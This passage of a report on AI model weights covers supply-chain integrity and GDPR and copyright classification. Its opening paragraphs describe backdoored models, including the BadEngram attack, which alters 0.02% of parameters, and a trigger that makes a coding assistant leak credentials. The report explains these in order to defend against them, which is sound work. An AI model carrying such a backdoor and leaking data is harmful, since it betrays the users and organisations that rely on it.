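If the check succeeds, the file is the one that the holder of the private key signed. This rules out tampering in transit, as long as nobody has stolen the key. It doesn't show whether the publisher's training data was clean, whether someone planted a backdoor before the signing, or what confidential information the model contains. Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so the shipbuilder has to sign its own version and record which base model it used.

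Many models have no signature. The guidance tells companies to record the integrity of such a model as an open risk, but leaves them to decide whether to use it. They can look for other evidence of its origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a tool that tests whether two models have a common ancestor. It first compares their designs. If that is inconclusive, it compares patterns in the weights that tend to survive fine-tuning, such as the relationships between the numbers that represent different tokens.

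The tool could expose a publisher who modified someone else's model but claims to have trained it from scratch. It is much less useful for detecting a backdoor, because a comparison that still recognises a model after fine-tuning would probably also recognise it after an attacker had changed 0.02% of its parameters, as in the BadEngram attack.

Behavioural tests remain useful for finding faults that appear without a special trigger. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA released a set of these tests, Model Risk Bench, on 1 December. But a model can still have a backdoor even if it comes from a reputable publisher, carries a valid signature and passes every test. The shipbuilder can limit the damage by restricting what the model can access. If a coding assistant has no access to the project's credentials, a trigger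 can't make it leak them.

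## How data protection and copyright law classify weights

An organisation can choose its own sensitivity label for a model, but regulators and courts decide whether the weights are personal data or a copy of somebody's book. They disagree about whether weights contain such material or only the means to produce it. If the phone company's weights file contains Ms Lindqvist's number, she has rights over the file under European law. If a file contains a novel, anyone who copies the file also copies the novel. If a file contains only the means to produce the number or the novel, the rules would apply to the model's outputs and not to the weights.

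### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR covers information about identified or identifiable people, but not anonymous information. In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a finished model always falls outside the GDPR, even if it was trained on personal data. National authorities had no common position on this, and the EDPB is the EU body that keeps their application of the GDPR consistent.

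The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely: that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, and that queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. The likelihood of each must be insignificant, taking into account every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. National authorities judge each case from the company's documentation. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, and that withstanding known attacks does not show that a model would withstand others.

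An authority can apply this test without knowing how the weights store information. If a model would produce Ms Lindqvist's number only once in 10²⁷ attempts, the number may technically be in the weights, but the model would presumably still count as anonymous unless someone found a better way to extract it.

In July 2026, the EDPB adopted broader guidance on all kinds of anonymous data, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Brännvall and colleagues, who replied to the consultation, caution that the published version may change.

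The guidelines set three criteria for anonymity, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Roughly, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something specific about that person. Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, while data that fails one needs further analysis and may still be anonymous.

Inference is the main concern for models. According to Brännvall and colleagues, the guidelines treat a model as aggregated data that someone can query about an individual. An inference counts only if it could affect the person's rights or interests and depends on that person's own data, not just on general knowledge.

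The same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. Suppose a phone company lends a model trained on customer data to a research institute that can't extract anything about the customers with its own means. The weights could be anonymous for the institute but still personal data for the phone company. If the institute is likely to pass the file to someone who could identify the customers, the weights become personal data for the institute too. A contract that forbids extraction helps only a little, because the European Data Protection Board doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. The Board also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to attempt extraction.

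Under the draft, a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal data counts as personal in its entirety unless its holder treats the parts separately. The phone company could separate the two kinds of data in a customer table, but not in a weights file. If the rule applies to models as written, one exposed customer among 100,000 would make the entire model personal data.

### Whether weights can be personal data at all

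Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in a discussion paper in July 2024, before the Board's opinion. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) summarise its argument to criticise it. They say the authority holds that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights, so the model learns how tokens relate to one another and stores no personal data. In 2023, the Danish authority had compared models to statistical reports, which aren't personal data if they contain only aggregated conclusions.

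Nolte and colleagues reply that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR. A JPEG file is personal data if it shows an identifiable person, even though nobody can read a face in its bytes. They also distinguish models from statistical reports, because nobody can type a name into a report and get that person's details back. Inaccurate data about someone is still personal data, so a model's unreliability does not exclude it from the definition.

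The Hamburg authority's conclusion doesn't follow from its description of training, which is accurate but incomplete. Suppose that after the words "Maria Lindqvist's phone number is", the model gives each of the seven correct digits a probability of 0.99. It will output the full number 93% of the time. Although the file contains only weights that produce probabilities, anyone who has it can get her number almost as reliably as from a database.

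Nolte and colleagues also make a weaker argument. They edited GPT-J so that it named Macron instead of Trump as the US president, and they take this as proof that the model stores personal data that people can change. But the results of Hase and colleagues suggest that a successful edit may just override a fact, so it proves little about whether the model stored it. The unedited model's answer was better evidence, since the model had no source for the name other than its weights.

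They also define anonymity too strictly when they write that singling out, linking and inferring must all be impossible. Under the Board's draft, the likelihood of identifying someone doesn't have to be zero. A model trained on personal data could therefore be anonymous if it never reveals any of that data, and Hamburg and its critics would then agree about the result.

KC and colleagues take a position between the two. They argue that memorization is already processing and needs a legal justification, even if nobody ever extracts the data. In their view, the harm grows as the information becomes easier to obtain or moves into settings where the person it describes didn't expect it.

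### Access, correction and erasure

If a model is personal data, almost anything a company does with it counts as processing under the GDPR. Nolte and colleagues give storing, downloading, fine-tuning and sharing the file as examples, all of which would need a legal basis such as consent or a legitimate interest. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

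People can also ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. The phone company can look up Ms Lindqvist in its database, but Nolte and colleagues can only suggest that it search the model by prompting it in various ways, perhaps with prompts she proposes, and seeing which answers recur. The company would have to warn her that the results are incomplete and that some may be fabricated. It could check the answers against its customer records, but a developer that trained its model on web pages may have no other record of her. If the model produced three phone numbers for her, that developer couldn't tell which was hers.

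Correction has a similar problem. When Nolte and colleagues asked their edited model about the president in different words, its output was still "Trump". If the phone company edited its model to give one missed payment for Ms Lindqvist instead of two, a rephrased question could still produce the old answer.

To meet an erasure request, the company could retrain the model, attempt unlearning or filter the output. Nolte and colleagues think a filter might mean some providers don't have to remove data from the weights. This is plausible if the provider keeps the weights private, but not if other people can run them without the filter. The Board would have to say whether blocking an answer counts as erasing the data behind it.

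A company sometimes can't tell whether its model contains personal data to erase. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests its model, finds no significant leakage and releases it. A person later withdraws consent and asks the company to erase their data. The test measured leakage across many records, so it provides little evidence about this person's record. If the company has deleted its training data, it can't run a better comparison.

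Nolte and colleagues argue that such difficulties don't release a company from the law. This is a sound reading of the GDPR, which has no exception for data stored in a form that is hard to work with. But it leaves companies with duties that nobody currently knows how to carry out in full.

The classification also matters when the original training broke the law. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB says that authorities must decide case by case how far the breach affects later use. It also expects any other company that deploys the model to have checked how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect it. Authorities therefore have a strong reason to examine the evidence when a developer that trained unlawfully claims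 that its weights are anonymous, because the developer benefits if they accept the claim.

### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

Courts paid little attention to the copyright status of weights until November 2025, when two European decisions reached opposite conclusions. Lemley and Cooper discuss both.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that appeared in ChatGPT's outputs. The regional court found that the model had memorized the lyrics and was therefore a copy of them under EU copyright law. This meant that OpenAI could infringe copyright through the weights as well as through ChatGPT's answers.

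The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court in London held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. According to the judgment, the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and a single image has only a limited effect on the weights.

Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, said in 2022 that the company had squeezed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes, which is one or two bytes per image. A file that small can't contain recognisable versions of most of the images. It could still contain a few, because models memorize some images much more than others, and researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion.

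The remark about pixel values is less persuasive, because a JPEG file can be a copy of a photograph even though it doesn't store pixel values directly either.

The two decisions conflict less than they first appear to, because the facts and legal questions differed. The Munich court had specific lyrics and outputs that matched them, while the London court considered a different kind of model and different evidence. Getty also claimed that the model was itself an infringing copy that Stability AI had imported into the UK. A British case about one photograph that a model reproduces closely could end differently. Both decisions come from courts of first instance, and Lemley and Cooper report that the Munich case is under appeal.

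### American law so far

No US court has decided whether a model contains copies of the works it memorized, although more than 100 copyright lawsuits over generative AI are pending. Courts have generally rejected some plaintiffs' argument that a model is a derivative work (an adaptation) of everything in its training data, and the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called it "nonsensical". A derivative work has to be substantially similar to the original, and training a model on a book doesn't make the model similar to the book.

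The US Copyright Office took a broader view in a 2025 report. In Lemley and Cooper's summary, the Office reasons that because weights are fixed in a tangible medium, anything they contain is also a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cites no case in support. The argument also assumes that the weights contain the work, and whether they do is the hard question.

The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. Weights on a disk could meet this definition. But under the Act, a work is fixed only if the author authorised the fixation, so on a literal reading no unauthorised copy could ever exist. Courts have ignored this drafting error for decades, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that the wording alone is not enough to settle the status of weights.

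If a model contains a copy of a novel, every copy of the weights file contains one too. Developers who publish their weights would be affected more than those who keep them private, because each download would create another copy. A court could also order a company to destroy the model, as some plaintiffs have requested, and unlearning is too unreliable to offer as a milder remedy.

The owner of the model might still win. In *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, judges held that training language models on books was fair use, an exception to copyright. Lemley and Cooper think much of the same reasoning could apply to copies inside the weights. A third court rejected a fair use defence for a legal research tool that competed with the owner of its training data. Courts also disregard trivial copying. Lemley and Cooper suggest extending that rule to copies that users can't practically extract,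 but no court has done so.

### Weights as a compressed copy

Many people who think that weights can be copies compare training to compression. In *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) describe training as compressing the data into the weights and running the model as decompressing it, with the prompt as the key that selects what to recover. They conclude that the weights are either a copy of the training works or, more likely, a derivative work.

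As evidence of memorization, they gave a Llama 3 model the start of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence Noam Chomsky invented as an example of grammatical nonsense. After "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It assigned each of the next three words a probability above 0.9. Ordinary English usage alone would not make "sleep" a likely word after "ideas". But linguists have quoted this sentence for decades, so the test is little evidence of how well the model memorized a typical sentence in its training data.

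The amount of compression is a bigger problem for the comparison. The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 255 trillion bits at 17 bits per token. Its 70 billion weights take up about 1.1 trillion bits, a ratio of roughly 230 to 1. A ZIP file returns every document exactly, which would be impossible at this ratio. Even a heavily compressed photograph preserves something of every part of the picture, whereas a model may retain one whole novel and almost nothing specific from another.

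Franceschelli and colleagues accept that the loss varies from work to work but still treat the weights as a copy or derivative of the training data as a whole. They also argue that generating an output would need permission from the owners of the training works. This requirement would apply even to a business letter that resembles nothing in the training data. US courts have refused to treat every output as a derivative work.

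The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects that "compression" makes people think of MP3 files, which a model doesn't resemble. Lemley and Cooper agree that the everyday image can mislead, but they defend the technical meaning, in which better predictions allow shorter codes. They limit the comparison to passages a model has memorized. It can explain how weights might contain a copy of *1984*, but testing is needed to establish that they contain a copy of any particular book.

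### A copy only if it is easy to get out

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, because a short prompt produces nearly all of it, with the same result each time. It would not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, which nobody has managed to extract. They think a model probably does not contain a copy of a work that appears only after hundreds or thousands of attempts.

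They support the test by asking how much the user has to supply. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types the play, so it would be absurd to say that Word contains it. To open a file on a disk, the user supplies only its name. In the video game *No Man's Sky*, which generates new planets as the player reaches them, a court would probably say that a planet doesn't exist until the player gets there. A passage that a model produces once in 1,000 attempts seems to them more like one of those planets. If the model already contains that passage, they argue, it also contains the other 999 outputs and more possible texts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

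This last argument isn't convincing, and Lemley and Cooper partly concede the point. In their example, the memorized passage has a probability of one in 1,000, and each of the other outputs perhaps one in 100 million. The model therefore produces the memorized passage repeatedly but may never produce any of the others twice. This difference comes from the training data, so a court could treat the memorized passage as stored without treating the others as stored.

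The test also has no threshold for the number of attempts allowed. A program can easily make a thousand attempts, which would exhaust a person. At half a cent per thousand tokens, which is more than RAND's estimate for running stolen weights, generating a 50-token passage 1,000 times costs 25 cents. A court would have to decide how much of the book a user may put in the prompt, since Llama reproduced much of *Beloved* only when given very long prompts.

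Lemley and Cooper write that memorized text is in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it, yet their proposed test makes the legal answer depend on how easily someone can. They defend the test as a prediction of what courts will do under the current statute, and they call the result unsatisfying as policy.

### When the method changes and the file doesn't

If Llama 3.1 70B has a 0.1% probability of continuing a certain page of a novel word for word, a tester who always picks the most probable next token may never see the text. A tester who samples at random would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Under the functional test, both results suggest that the model contains no copy of the page.

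Another tester then tries beam search and gets a nearly exact version of the page on the first attempt, as Cooper and colleagues often did. Repeating the search gives the same text every time. The page is now straightforward to extract, so the model contains a copy, even though Meta hasn't changed the weights.

Easy extraction could be only evidence of a copy, or it could be what makes something a copy. On the first view, the file contained a copy from the day Meta released it, and everyone who downloaded it copied the page, though no test known at the time could have shown this. On the second, the file became a copy when a researcher found a better method, although nobody had changed the file. Lemley and Cooper mostly treat extraction as evidence. They expect later methods to extract more text, so even their answer on *Sandman Slim* is provisional.

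Under the draft European guidelines, a company must allow for foreseeable advances in technology when it first assesses whether its data is anonymous, and the EDPB recommends that it repeat the assessment from time to time. If identification becomes likely enough to matter, the data becomes personal again, and the company is responsible for what it does with the data from then on. If the company has published the weights, anyone else who can now extract the data will need a legal basis for keeping their copy, even though it counted as anonymous when they downloaded it.
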